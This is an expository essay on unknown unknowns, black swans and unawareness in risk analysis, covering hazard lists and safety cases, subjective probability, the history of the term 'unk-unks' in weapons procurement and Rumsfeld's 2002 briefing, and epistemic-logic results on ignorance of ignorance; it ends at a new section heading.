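# Unknown unknowns, black swans and ontological uncertainty in risk analysis

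## What a hazard analysis claims and what it can leave out

Risk analysis is the study of the harm an activity could cause and how much anyone knows about that harm beforehand. Engineers carry it out before they open an oil platform or fly a new aircraft, and regulators often require it. It starts from a list of things that could go wrong, and the terms in this field mostly concern what that list is missing. An unknown unknown is a gap in knowledge that the analysts are unaware of. A black swan is an extreme event that is surprising given someone's knowledge and beliefs. Ontological uncertainty is uncertainty about which kinds of things and interactions exist or will exist.

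### Hazards and the people who list them

A hazard is a condition or event that can lead to harm. *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems* (Leong, Kelly and Alexander, 2017) lists as examples component failures, unsafe human behaviour, unexpected software interactions, poor safety practice and unwanted changes in the surroundings.

A hazard analysis is a structured search for a system's hazards and their causes. It can draw only on what the people doing it have learned and the information they have at the time. Leong and colleagues imagine a safety meeting before a flight trial where two concerns could easily be left off the hazard list, even though people in the room know about them. The operators ask whether a piece of equipment can work in a certain flight profile, and nobody can answer because the design documents contain no operating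 specifications. The project managers knew about that gap but did not expect it to need attention after the design phase, and they never followed it up. A junior engineer worries that the pilot will have too many tasks at once and may lose concentration, but he is unsure whether this counts as a safety matter, so he stays quiet.

Writers on risk define the word differently. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, follow the common usage, in which risk is a function of consequences and their likelihoods, and uncertainty describes how far one can trust the estimate. *Black Swans* (2017), an industry guide from the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association to which the risk scholar Terje Aven was a key contributor, includes uncertainty in the definition of risk, as an event and its consequences together with uncertainty about whether the event will happen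 and what the consequences will be. Under the common definition, a hazard that nobody listed adds nothing to the calculated risk and can at best appear in a remark about how far to trust the figure. Under the Norwegian definition, that hazard is part of the risk whether or not anyone has described it, so this definition is more useful for studying omissions.

Operators in many industries must also produce a safety case, a document that argues from their analysis to a conclusion about safety. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. The British Standards Institution's glossary entry *safety case* (2023) uses "acceptably safe" instead of "safe", which implies that some risk remains and that someone has to judge whether it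 is tolerable.

A safety case often lists the hazards and a control for each, then concludes that the system is safe enough. That conclusion follows only if no other hazard matters. The claim that a hazard analysis has found every hazard that matters is called the completeness claim. A safety case may leave this claim unstated, but its argument still depends on it.

### Wrong entries and missing entries

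Suppose the hazard list for a chemical plant includes "relief valve sticks shut", with an estimate of how often this happens. A reviewer who doubts the entry can read the maintenance records, test the valve or recalculate the pressure in the tank. If a hazard is missing from the list, the reviewer has no entry to check. She would have to think of the hazard herself, and if she has the same training as the analysts, she will probably think of the same things they did. Correctly listed hazards, however many there are, cannot prove that the list is complete, because a single omission would make that claim false.

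A reviewer can compare the list with other lists. Leong and colleagues built a reference for this purpose from a literature review of more than 30 safety-related topics. They found that every field overlooked some kinds of cause. One classification of human factors covers complacency, distraction and confusion in detail but does not deal with technology, while a taxonomy of failure mechanisms covers kinetic, chemical and electrical causes. The merged reference groups causes under six headings (human, organisation, technology, process, information and environment). A team that sees "distraction" under the human heading might well reconsider the overloaded pilot.

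The comparison reveals omissions only where the two lists differ, so it misses anything absent from both. Leong and colleagues write that their reference "cannot claim to be complete", and they warn against relying on it too heavily. Their evidence is modest. They showed that the approach could fit into existing hazard analysis techniques and had the potential to identify further causes, and they call it plausible that safety assurance would improve.

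### Probability as a degree of belief

After listing a hazard, analysts usually assign it a probability. Classical statistics defines a probability as the share of trials in which an event occurs as the number of trials grows without limit. One can imagine rolling a die forever, but an offshore platform operates through next year only once, so the definition fits it poorly. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association therefore treats a probability as a measure of how strongly an analyst believes that an event will occur, given what the analyst knows. This is written P(A|K), where A is the event, the vertical bar means "given", and K is the background knowledge, which consists of the data, models and assumptions on which the assigned probability depends.

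The association gives the example of a large leak on a platform. Historical statistics might show 2 such leaks per 100 platform-years. This platform has never had a large leak but has had quite a lot of smaller ones. The analyst has to decide which other platforms are comparable and which incidents count, and may settle on 5 in 100. This means she thinks the leak is as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn with 5 red balls and 95 of other colours. Different assumptions would produce a different figure, and on this view there is no true probability to correct either figure against. The association applies the same reasoning to dice. Someone convinced that a die favours fours may assign a probability of 0.2 to a four. If a later test shows that the die is normal, the earlier assignment still wasn't wrong, because it was based on different background knowledge.

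This shifts scrutiny from the number to K, the background knowledge behind it, and doesn't justify writing down any number. The association's example of two coins shows why K needs that scrutiny. Suppose you toss an ordinary coin and assign a probability of 0.5 to heads. Your background knowledge is strong, since the two sides are symmetrical and long experience with such coins supports the figure. Now suppose you must assign a probability to heads for a second coin, which you can't see and which could be normal or abnormal. Most people would again say 0.5 despite knowing almost nothing about the coin, so the number alone doesn't show how strong the knowledge behind it is.

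Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the calculation. Let α be the coin's chance of landing heads, and let p(α) be the weight that an observer puts on each possible value of α. The probability of heads on one toss is the average of α under those weights:

P(heads) = ∫ α p(α) dα

The probability of heads on one toss is 1/2 both for a coin known to be fair, where all the weight is on α = 1/2, and for a coin the observer knows nothing about, where the weight is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The two coins differ over two tosses. The probability of two heads in a row is the average of α², which is 1/4 for the fair coin and 1/3 for the unknown one. If the first toss lands heads, the probability of heads on the second stays at 1/2 for the fair coin but rises to 2/3 for the unknown one.

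The same arithmetic matters in engineering. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) point out in *Aleatory or epistemic?* that lack of knowledge can make random events depend on one another, and that analysts may overlook this dependence if they misjudge the kind of uncertainty they face. Two backup pumps of a new design are like two tosses of the unseen coin. If nobody knows how often the design fails, one pump's failure is evidence that the other may fail too, and an analyst who multiplies the two failure probabilities will underestimate the chance that both fail.

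K can also contain hidden assumptions of a more ordinary kind. An analyst of bus accidents may assume that all passengers wear seat belts when only a few do. The association wants analysts to judge the strength of their knowledge alongside the probability. It proposes that if a probability falls below the acceptance limit by a moderate or narrow margin and the knowledge behind it is not strong, the operator should treat the risk as unacceptable and take measures to reduce it.

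Even with such a rule, an analyst cannot assign P(A|K) until somebody has named the event A, and nobody has named a hazard that is missing from the list. The omission is then part of K, as an unstated assumption that there is nothing further to consider.

### Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

Most of the literature divides uncertainty into aleatory uncertainty, which comes from variation that the chosen model treats as random, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge that study could in principle reduce. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Uncertainty about whether the coin will show heads or tails is aleatory, while uncertainty about whether "kichwa" means head or tail is epistemic. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary can resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

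Whether an uncertainty is epistemic or aleatory depends on the model. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise. *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (2021) gives the example of a coin toss, where the uncertainty becomes epistemic if a physical model could predict the result exactly from the initial conditions. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show the same shift in data analysis. Two groups that overlap on one measured property may separate completely when a second is added, so that variation that looked random turns out to have an explanation.

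Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) draw the line differently in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*. They treat aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure and epistemic uncertainty as a property of the person analysing it. They add that the two usually occur together. Wind varies, for example, and engineers estimate its long-term statistics from limited records, so their description of that variation is itself uncertain. In their numerical example, a structure has a mean strength of 50 and a mean load of 20, with standard deviations of 10 and 4. If those values are exact and both quantities are normally distributed, the probability of failure is about 0.0027. If the true mean strength were 45, the probability would be about 0.010, nearly four times as high.

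The two ways of separating aleatory from epistemic uncertainty lead to much the same calculation while the model stays fixed, but they differ when somebody proposes a better model. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's test is then safer because it does not require anyone to know which variation is inherently random.

A missing hazard is hard to classify as either aleatory or epistemic. It is epistemic in the broad sense that it reflects a lack of knowledge. But Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's test depends on whether the modeller can see a way to reduce the uncertainty, and a modeller cannot apply it to a hazard they have never thought of. For a related reason, Kutej and Rass treat ignorance as a separate category. People who do not know the relevant outcomes or mechanisms cannot specify a probability distribution or even a plausible range. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the point with a coin.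 Repeated tosses reveal its bias if the coin stays the same, but they help little if someone may swap the coin between tosses or if a new rule adds "invalid" as a possible result.

### Unknown to whom, and when?

In an example from the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association, people drink every day from a container that normally holds water. One day John drinks from it and the liquid is poisonous. This is a complete surprise to John, but he could have learned of the danger by asking around first, because other people know that such a thing can happen. In a second version, risk analysts examine the container, but their knowledge is limited and they overlook a type of liquid that other specialists know about. The junior engineer's worry about the pilot was also missing from the analysis but known to someone, who in that case was sitting at the table.

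What counts as unknown depends on the date as much as on the person. The association reports that until about 1960, the accepted view was that natural gas could not explode in the open air. Experiments supported this view, but they used too little gas. Later trials with larger quantities showed that all hydrocarbon gases can explode in the open. An analyst who left open-air explosions off a hazard list in 1955 shared the whole field's ignorance, but one who left them off after those trials missed something that other people knew.

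How surprising an accident is also depends on how many systems the observer is considering. Suppose analysts assign an accident on one platform a probability of 1 in 10,000. The platform's crew would be astonished if it happened. Someone responsible for 100 such platforms would be much less surprised, because the probability of the accident happening on at least one of them is about 1 in 100.

For these reasons the association insists that a statement about lack of knowledge should specify who lacks it and when. The labels "known unknown" and "unknown unknown" need the same two details, as does the excuse that an accident was unthinkable, which the association notes people can use as an argument for doing nothing. The details also point to different remedies. If a colleague knows of the hazard, the analysts need to ask, but if nobody does, the choice is between new research and a system that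 can withstand surprises.

That leaves two questions. The first is which unknowns a hazard analysis can reduce and which will remain however well the analysts work. The second is which kinds of unknowns general-purpose AI models contain. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build them into many different products.

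## Known unknowns and unknown unknowns: where the matrix came from

A known unknown, unlike an unknown unknown, is a gap in knowledge that the analysts are aware of, such as the missing operating specifications in the flight-trial meeting. Both terms became famous in 2002, when Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, used them at a press briefing. People who bought and built American weapons had been using the terms since the 1960s, mostly in arguments over cost.

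### Unk-unks in weapons procurement

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense pressed contractors to commit to a price before they had finished developing a weapon. Costs kept overrunning, and in 1968 the Aerospace Industries Association sponsored a study that attributed the overruns to the department's purchasing policies. The OSD Historical Office's *Adapting to Flexible Response*, an official Pentagon history, describes how one participant, Hudson Drake of the contractor North American Rockwell, argued that a contractor has to solve two kinds of technological unknowns. The contractor is aware of the first kind, believes it can solve them, and can estimate their cost with considerable precision. It cannot estimate the cost of the second kind, which Drake called "unanticipated unknowns" and considered more important.

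On the Air Force's C-5A transport plane, for example, brakes of ordinary carbon or alloy steel proved inadequate, so engineers had to develop new ones made of beryllium. A 1965 directive already barred the department from signing a development contract until the basic technology was ready. Drake argued that no procedure could guarantee that the technology was ready for any project of more than trivial size. Every project in the association's review had needed substantial technical revision during development.

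Lieutenant General William B. Bunker used the modern wording in the same year, when he divided the technical problems of complex weapons into known unknowns and unknown unknowns. By August 1969 the industry had shortened the second term, and Fortune ran an article headed "For Lockheed, Everything's Coming Up Unk-Unks". According to Time's *The Troubled Blue Yonder*, Lockheed had agreed to build the C-5A at a price that later seemed arbitrarily low, and had relied on Rolls-Royce to supply engines for its TriStar airliner at an unrealistically low price. Both the C-5A and the Rolls-Royce engine turned out to have many unk-unks.

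It is hard to tell how much of the overspending the unk-unks explain. A contractor that has bid too low has an incentive to blame unforeseeable problems. The OSD Historical Office also reports that competition for funds regularly produced overly optimistic estimates, and that was foreseeable. But people with no contract to defend also took unk-unks seriously. Gilbert Fitzhugh, an insurance executive who chaired a presidential panel on defence, told a Senate committee in 1971 that engineers can plan for some unknowns from experience but that unk-unks always turn up too. Acquisition Talk's *You can’t place a price on an unknown* (2021) takes its title from his conclusion, which he thought especially true when development may take ten years.

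Nobody seems to know who coined the terms. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde write in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty* that engineers knew the distinction in the 1950s, but their source dates from 1992. In *unknown unknowns*, a post to a mailing list for word researchers, Lighter (2011) mentions a possible use in a 1950 social work journal that he could not confirm. The biochemist Melvin Calvin spoke of the known unknown and the unknown unknown in a 1962 speech to graduates. The weapons industry probably spread the terms without inventing them.

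Users also disagreed about how strict the second term is. The entry *unk-unk* on the website of A Way with Words, an American radio programme about language, defines an unk-unk as something that nobody has imagined or could have imagined. It also quotes a looser definition from the systems engineer Alexander Kossiakoff, for whom unk-unks are the problems that a team discovers during development and did not identify at the outset. A problem that a team missed because it was in a hurry is an unk-unk under Kossiakoff's definition but not under the first.

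### D'Appolonia on uranium waste

The terms had reached hazard assessment by 1979, when Elio D'Appolonia, a consulting engineer from Pittsburgh, used them at British Columbia's public inquiry into uranium mining. He was giving evidence on tailings impoundments, the dams and basins that hold waste from ore processing. A writer in Geotechnical News (2015) remembered the testimony because he had wondered at the time why he hadn't thought of the distinction himself.

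D'Appolonia was worried about site conditions that become apparent only during construction or operation, when they may already be damaging the facility or endangering the public. His known unknowns are conditions that engineers can reasonably anticipate from past cases but cannot quantify, because they result from recognised but poorly understood phenomena. His unknown unknowns are conditions that engineers cannot anticipate from experience or investigation, because the phenomena have no precedent and no theory gives reason to expect them. He thought unknown unknowns could pose the greater risk for that reason.

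Drake thought a contractor could put a fairly precise cost on the unknowns it was aware of, whereas D'Appolonia's known unknowns are hard to quantify. An analyst who follows D'Appolonia would therefore list such a hazard but hesitate to give it a probability. D'Appolonia also judges by what the whole profession has experienced or worked out in theory, while Drake was concerned with what one contractor had anticipated. A phenomenon that the profession knows about is a known unknown under D'Appolonia's definitions, even if a particular design team never thinks of it.

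### Was metal fatigue unknown?

Metal fatigue in the de Havilland Comet is a stock example of an unknown unknown. John Newhouse used it in a 1982 New Yorker article on the aerospace industry. Fatigue is cracking caused by repeated loads that are each too small to break the metal. The Comet, the first jet airliner in commercial service, flew high with a pressurised cabin, so each flight stretched the fuselage and then relaxed it. Two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean in 1954. Government engineers at Farnborough then put a whole Comet in a water tank and repeatedly pressurised the cabin to imitate flights. The cabin burst after about 3,000 flights, counting both real and simulated ones.

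August Wöhler had studied fatigue in German railway axles about a century earlier, and de Havilland's designers knew of it. They believed that a cabin which withstood twice its working pressure would also last in service. In 1953 they tested a section of cabin for fatigue, and it survived more than 15,000 pressure cycles. But they had already used the same section for the overpressure tests, which had stretched the metal at the most heavily stressed points and made it more resistant to cracking. The cabins that carried passengers had never been tested so severely.

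By D'Appolonia's definition, then, fatigue in the Comet was not an unknown unknown, since both experience and theory were available. The example does fit Rumsfeld's later definition of unknown unknowns as gaps in knowledge that we don't know exist, though the gap was narrower than "metal fatigue". The designers wrongly thought they knew how long this particular cabin would last. i2Insights' *How can we know unknown unknowns?* treats the difference between things we mistakenly think we know and things we are unaware of as probably the most important one among unknown unknowns. The Comet's designers had thought about fatigue but were mistaken, and a fatigue test on a fresh section of cabin could have corrected them.

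### Rumsfeld's answer

The term was also in common use at NASA, and it appears in 1981 congressional hearings on the agency's procurement. In his memoir, *Known and Unknown*, Rumsfeld writes that he first heard a variant of "known unknowns" from William R. Graham, a former NASA administrator. The two men served in the late 1990s on a commission that assessed the ballistic missile threat from other countries. Its members worried that some intelligence briefers, having no information about a possible activity, inferred that it had not happened. In some cases the missiles proved more advanced than thought. Rumsfeld used all three of his categories in a speech in February 2000, two years before the briefing that made them famous.

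At that briefing, on 12 February 2002, a reporter mentioned reports that there was no evidence of a direct link between Baghdad and some terrorist organisations, and asked whether there was any evidence that Iraq had tried or was willing to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld answered that reports of something not having happened always interested him. He then distinguished known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know", and added that the last tend to be the difficult ones (CNN, 2002).

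Someone then asked whether this was an unknown unknown, and Rumsfeld declined to say. By his own definitions it was a known unknown at most, because the reporter had just named the gap in knowledge. Later in the briefing, a reporter objected that the original question was whether Rumsfeld knew of any evidence, not whether something was unknowable. Rumsfeld said he could have answered that the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, then added that he was aware of a lot of evidence involving Iraq on a lot of subjects.

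The maxim is only partly right, because missing evidence counts for more when the search was good. Suppose an investigator gives a link a probability of 1/2 before searching. If the link is real, the search will find evidence of it with probability d, and it never produces a false alarm. When the search finds nothing, the probability of a link becomes

P(link | nothing found) = (1 − d) / (2 − d)

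With d = 0.8 the probability drops to about 0.17, but with d = 0.1 it drops only to about 0.47. The briefers on Rumsfeld's commission had in effect assumed a high d without checking it. Hazard analysts make the same mistake if they treat a hazard as unlikely because a superficial search found no sign of it.

### Two grids with different axes

Rumsfeld named three categories at the briefing, and later writers arranged them in a two-by-two grid, often called the Rumsfeld matrix. In the version in Wikipedia's *There are unknown unknowns* (2024), one axis is whether we understand something and the other is whether we are aware of it. The grid adds a fourth category, unknown knowns, which the philosopher Slavoj Žižek described as beliefs that people pretend not to know they hold.

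The same article traced the idea of unknown unknowns to the Johari window, a grid devised in 1955 by two American psychologists, Joseph Luft and Harrington Ingham. That origin is doubtful, because the grid does not show whether people are aware of their own ignorance. It sorts a person's behaviour, feelings and motives by whether the person knows of them and whether other people do. Its four panes are "open" (known to both), "hidden" (known only to the person), "blind" (known only to others) and "unknown" (known to neither).

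Placing one hazard in both grids shows the difference. Suppose a weak layer of clay lies under the site of a tailings dam. The designers are the "self" in the Johari window and the "we" in Rumsfeld's definitions.

| Who knows what about the clay | Johari window | Rumsfeld grid |
|---|---|---|
| The designers have never considered a clay layer, but a local well driller has hit it | Blind | Unknown unknown |
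| The designers suspect a clay layer, but nobody has drilled to find out | Unknown | Known unknown |
| Nobody has found the layer or thought of it | Unknown | Unknown unknown |

The two grids agree only in the last row. An engineer who takes Johari's "unknown" pane for Rumsfeld's unknown unknowns will put the suspected layer there, and may conclude that nothing can be done about it, even though a borehole would show whether it exists. The engineer will also leave out the layer that the driller has hit, although it can surprise the designers just as badly. Many writers on risk call that layer an unknown known, which adds Johari's question of what other people know to Rumsfeld's grid.

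Rumsfeld calls the attacks of 11 September 2001 perhaps the most horrific unknown unknown that America has experienced. If the US government is the "self" in the Johari window, the plot belongs in the blind pane, because the hijackers knew about it and the government did not. Better intelligence could therefore, in principle, have uncovered it.

### Ridicule, defence and excuse

The Plain English Campaign, a British group that opposes jargon, gave Rumsfeld its Foot in Mouth award for 2003. The Slate columnist Hart Seely laid the passage out as a poem called "The Unknown", and a pianist later set Seely's collection of Rumsfeld poems to music. But the columnist Mark Steyn called the remark a brilliant distillation of quite a complex matter, and the economist John Quiggin thought the point valid and important even if the language was tortured. Faulkner and colleagues also see merit in it, arguing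 that awareness of a gap in knowledge is crucial because it determines whether people take the gap into account at all.

The defenders are right about the distinction, but that doesn't answer the reporter's objection at the briefing. The original question was about evidence, and Rumsfeld replied with a general point about the limits of knowledge. People can answer questions about an accident or a cost overrun in the same way. *Reducing Unwelcome Surprises in Project Management*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that many so-called unk-unks are things that no one bothered to find out. Planners resist spending money on projects that may never happen, and once a project is approved, its managers feel already behind and want to start, so they may know far less than they could.

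Calling the Comet's fatigue life an unknown unknown draws attention away from the test that de Havilland could have run. i2Insights suggests spending time with people whose knowledge differs from ours and who can point out what we have missed, but adds that most of us prefer people who share our beliefs and blind spots. A company that attributes an accident to an unknown unknown should also have to say whom it had asked and what it had tested.

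## What it means not to know that you do not know

Rumsfeld's definitions refer to gaps in knowledge, but he did not say what counts as knowledge. Faulkner and colleagues count a belief as knowledge if it is approximately true and reasonably well justified for the purpose at hand. A watch that runs three minutes slow usually gives you knowledge of the time, but not if you are working out how long you have to escape a time bomb. An unknown is then any fact about which a person has no belief, a false belief, or a belief without good enough grounds. It is a known unknown only if the person knows about the gap and has it in mind at the relevant time.

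This leaves out gaps that people knew about but forgot. The project managers in the flight-trial example knew that the operating specifications were missing. If they had forgotten this by the day of the meeting, the gap was neither a known unknown nor an unknown unknown, but the analysis would still have missed it.

### The roulette player and 00

Faulkner and colleagues also classify the possible answers to a question that someone cannot yet answer. If a roulette player asks where the ball will land on the next spin, the possible answers are pockets. A European wheel has pockets numbered 1 to 36 and a 0, and an American wheel adds a 00. The classification sorts answers by whether the player has thought of them, whether she regards them as possible, and whether they really are possible on that wheel, whatever she believes. Depending on the player and the wheel, 00 can fall into any of the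 six cells in their table.

| The player's view of 00 | American wheel: 00 can come up | European wheel: 00 cannot come up |
|---|---|---|
| She has thought of it and regards it as possible | She knows that the wheel is American | She mistakes the wheel for an American one |
| She has thought of it and regards it as impossible | She mistakes the wheel for a European one | She knows that the wheel is European |
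| She has never thought of it | She has never heard of American wheels | She has never heard of American wheels, and here it does no harm |

A person's subjective space of possibilities consists of the answers she has thought of and regards as possible. A hazard list is much the same thing for a team of analysts who ask what could cause harm. A real possibility can be missing from the list because somebody wrongly dismissed it or because nobody imagined it. Faulkner and colleagues read the writer Nassim Taleb's definition of a black swan as covering both cases. The difference matters to a reviewer because only people who dismissed a hazard can explain why they left it out.

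A roulette player who knows only European wheels gives each of the 37 numbers a probability of 1/37. The probabilities add up to 1, so her arithmetic looks fine, but they leave no probability for 00, which comes up on average once in 38 spins of an American wheel.

Even so, the next spin is not an unknown unknown for her, because she knows that she doesn't know where the ball will land. She has only failed to imagine one of the answers. With an unknown unknown, the subjective space of possibilities is empty, because someone who is unaware of a question cannot have considered any answers to it. The roulette player's unknown unknown is which type of wheel she is playing on. She has never wondered about this, since she thinks there is only one type.

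Whether an omission counts as an unknown unknown depends on how the question is worded. Every team of hazard analysts asks what could go wrong, so when they miss a hazard, they have asked the question but not thought of that answer. But if they never asked the narrower question of whether a certain alloy cracks in a certain coolant, their ignorance of the answer is an unknown unknown.

### Unawareness in symbols

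Economists and logicians use the term unawareness for failing to conceive of a possibility, as opposed to doubting it. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, describes it as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, give the example of a doctor 50 years earlier who was unaware of AIDS because she had not foreseen that such a disease could exist. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known at once that she didn't know.

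Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini proposed a formal definition in 1994. A person is unaware of p if she does not know p and does not know that she does not know it. Writing K for "she knows that", ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and":

U(p) = ¬K(p) ∧ ¬K(¬K(p))

The operators at the flight-trial meeting satisfied only the first half, because they knew that they didn't know whether the equipment would work.

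The definition is too broad in that it includes people who have thought about the question. The Comet's designers satisfy both halves of the definition because they wrongly thought they knew that the cabin would last, yet they had certainly considered whether it would. Dekel and colleagues object for a different reason, using a case in which a person satisfies both halves but knows that he doesn't know that he doesn't know p. They think that anyone with even this odd sort of knowledge about p is not unaware of it, so they treat the two halves as necessary but not sufficient for unawareness.

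### Why a single set of states fails

Economists usually model knowledge with a set of states, written Ω, where each state is a complete description of how the world might be. An event is the set of states in which something is true. In each state, a person regards certain states as possible, and she knows an event E if it is true in all of them. K(E) is the set of states in which she knows E, and U(E) is the set in which she is unaware of it.

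Dekel and colleagues test this with a story about Sherlock Holmes's companion, Dr Watson. If a man breaks into the house, the dog barks, and if a dog gets in, the cat howls. Watson understands either noise when he hears it. On a quiet night there has been no intruder, but Watson doesn't infer this and still regards all three states (a man, a dog or no intruder) as possible. He does not know that a man has broken in. Nor does he know that he doesn't know it, because in one of the states he regards as possible, the dog barks and he does know. By Modica and Rustichini's definition, he is unaware of the human intruder.

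The model implies that Watson is aware of being unaware of the intruder in particular, which makes no sense. The quiet night is the only state in which he is unaware of the intruder, so "Watson is unaware of the intruder" and "there has been no intruder" are the same event. Watson is aware of that event, and so he is aware of his own unawareness of the intruder.

Dekel and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Their theorem uses three conditions on unawareness and one on knowledge:

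- Plausibility: if she is unaware of E, she does not know E and does not know that she does not know it. U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E))
- KU introspection: there is no state in which she knows that she is unaware of E. K(U(E)) = ∅
- AU introspection: if she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of it. U(E) ⊆ U(U(E))
- Necessitation: she knows anything that is true in every state. K(Ω) = Ω

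Suppose she is unaware of E. By AU introspection, she is unaware of being unaware of it. By plausibility, she then does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of E. But KU introspection makes "she does not know that she is unaware of E" true in every state, so by necessitation she does know it. This is a contradiction, so she cannot have been unaware of E at all. Schipper fits the proof on one line:

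U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

Necessitation is the most obvious assumption to question. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that anyone who is unaware of something already violates necessitation, so it cannot be used to refute the standard model, and he proposes a revised version. In a second theorem, Dekel and colleagues had replaced necessitation with a weaker condition, that someone who is aware of p knows obvious truths about p, such as "p implies p". The result is hardly better, because a person who is unaware of one thing is then unaware of everything and knows nothing. The dispute is still open. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) separates three notions of awareness and defends the standard model for two of them.

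Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to the use of each state to describe the world both as the modeller sees it and as the person in the model sees it. If the person has never thought of a proposition p, then p should be neither true nor false in the states she regards as possible.

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, build this into a model with several sets of states, some described in a richer vocabulary than others. Schipper illustrates it with the sale of a firm whose shares are worth $100. The owner knows of a possible lawsuit that would take $20 off each share, and the buyer knows of a possible innovation that would add $20. Each has thought of only one possibility and knows that the other has not thought of it. The model has four sets of states, whose descriptions mention both possibilities, only the lawsuit, only the innovation, or neither. The owner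 regards only states in the lawsuit-only set as possible, but he has to use the set that mentions neither possibility when he considers what the buyer might be thinking.

The sentence "The owner does not know that he is unaware of the innovation" is true in the states of the richest set but has no truth value in the states that the owner regards as possible. Because it is no longer true everywhere, necessitation does not imply that he knows it, and the proof fails.

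The remedy depends on an observer who has thought of both possibilities. Nobody can draw such a diagram of their own unawareness, because they would have to include what they had not thought of. Schipper notes the same problem with an older kind of model, since showing it to the buyer would make him aware of the lawsuit.

### Fine's argument

Dekel and colleagues assumed that people cannot know they are unaware of a specific event. In *Ignorance of ignorance* (2018), the philosopher Kit Fine proves something very similar from general principles about knowledge. He calls a person ignorant whether p, written I(p), if she knows neither that p is true nor that it is false. She is second-order ignorant whether p, written I(I(p)), if she does not know whether she is ignorant whether p.

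Take an engineer who is second-order ignorant whether a weld has cracked. She cannot know that it has cracked, because she would then know that she knew it, and so would know that she was not ignorant. For the same reason she cannot know that it is sound. She is therefore ignorant whether the weld has cracked, and she does not know that she is. Fine calls this combination Rumsfeld ignorance:

I(p) ∧ ¬K(I(p))

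If she knew that she was in this position, she would know both halves of the formula. Knowing the first half means knowing that she is ignorant, so K(I(p)) would be true. But whatever she knows is true, so the second half would also be true, which makes K(I(p)) false. Because this is a contradiction, she cannot know that she is Rumsfeld ignorant, and it follows that she cannot know that she is second-order ignorant. A colleague can know that she is ignorant in this way, and she can find out later that she used to be.

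A person also could not discover her ignorance about the weld by writing down everything she knows and looking for what is missing, a method Fine considers. Her ignorance would be missing from the list, but she could not know that it was missing.

The proof uses a logic called S4, which assumes that whatever people know is true, that they know everything that follows logically from what they know, and that if they know something, they know that they know it. The last assumption, positive introspection, is the most disputed. A technician may remember a pressure limit correctly from her training and still doubt whether she really knows it. Fine concedes that the assumption is controversial and shows that his result fails without it, because a person can then consistently know of her own second-order ignorance. The assumption about logical consequences is also unrealistic, since no team works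 out everything that its knowledge implies. In *Axiomatizing Rumsfeld Ignorance*, Fan (2024) questions Fine's use of the same notion of knowledge at both levels. Fan lets the two notions differ and finds that most of the earlier results still hold.

Hazard analysts need only a simpler argument, which the logician Frederic Fitch published in 1963. *A Hierarchical Characterization of Ignorance in Epistemic Logic* (Aldini, Graziani and Tagliaferri, 2023) uses the term factive ignorance for the case in which something is true and a person does not know it. Let q be "this weld will fail in cold weather". A team cannot know both that q is true and that they do not know it, because they would have to know q, and then it would be false that they do not know it. This argument does not assume positive introspection, so doubts about that assumption do not affect it.

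### Knowing that something is missing

A team can still know that its list has omissions. It can accept "Some hazard is missing from our list" without contradicting itself, because the statement does not mention any particular hazard. Dekel and colleagues find it quite plausible that Watson knows there is something he is unaware of. The team's evidence would be the record of similar lists. Leong and colleagues, for example, found that every field they reviewed overlooked some kinds of cause. Such evidence may fall short of proof, but Carrara, Chiffi and colleagues argue in *We don't know we don't know* that people can be justified in asserting their second-order ignorance even where they cannot know it.

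Fine extends his result from one statement to any finite set of statements, which limits how far a team can narrow down what it has missed. If analysts write out 40 possible hazards, they cannot know that they are second-order ignorant about at least one of them, but they can know that there are hazards they have not written down.

A common response is to add an entry for "other hazards". Suppose the roulette player likewise adds "any other result" to her list. The list now covers 00, but she still cannot bet on 00 because she has never thought of it. She can set aside some probability for the new entry. If she sets aside 1/38 and divides the rest equally, each of her 37 numbers also gets 1/38, which is correct for an American wheel. But she has no basis for choosing 1/38 rather than 1/100, and on a European wheel the correct amount is zero.

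Faulkner and colleagues describe a similar limit in an example from the economist John Maynard Keynes, the prospect of a European war. A war either happens or it doesn't, so nobody can leave out an outcome. But people may be unaware of influences that will decide which outcome occurs, and they cannot account for them when they judge how likely war is.

Adding an "other hazards" entry to the list is honest and somewhat useful, because it makes the list's incompleteness a known unknown and leaves some probability for unlisted hazards. But it doesn't help analysts identify a specific hazard they have missed, such as an alloy nobody has thought about. It also makes the list complete only trivially, since every hazard is either listed or "other". An engineer can test whether a relief valve might stick shut, but can't test for "other hazards". If a safety case has to give a control for that entry,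 the only candidates are measures that work whatever the cause, such as building the plant far from any houses.

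## Levels of uncertainty from statistics to total ignorance

The Rumsfeld grid puts all known unknowns in a single cell, although some are much easier to quantify than others. Other writers have graded uncertainty by how much an analyst can say about an unknown, from a precise probability to nothing.

### Knight on champagne and factories

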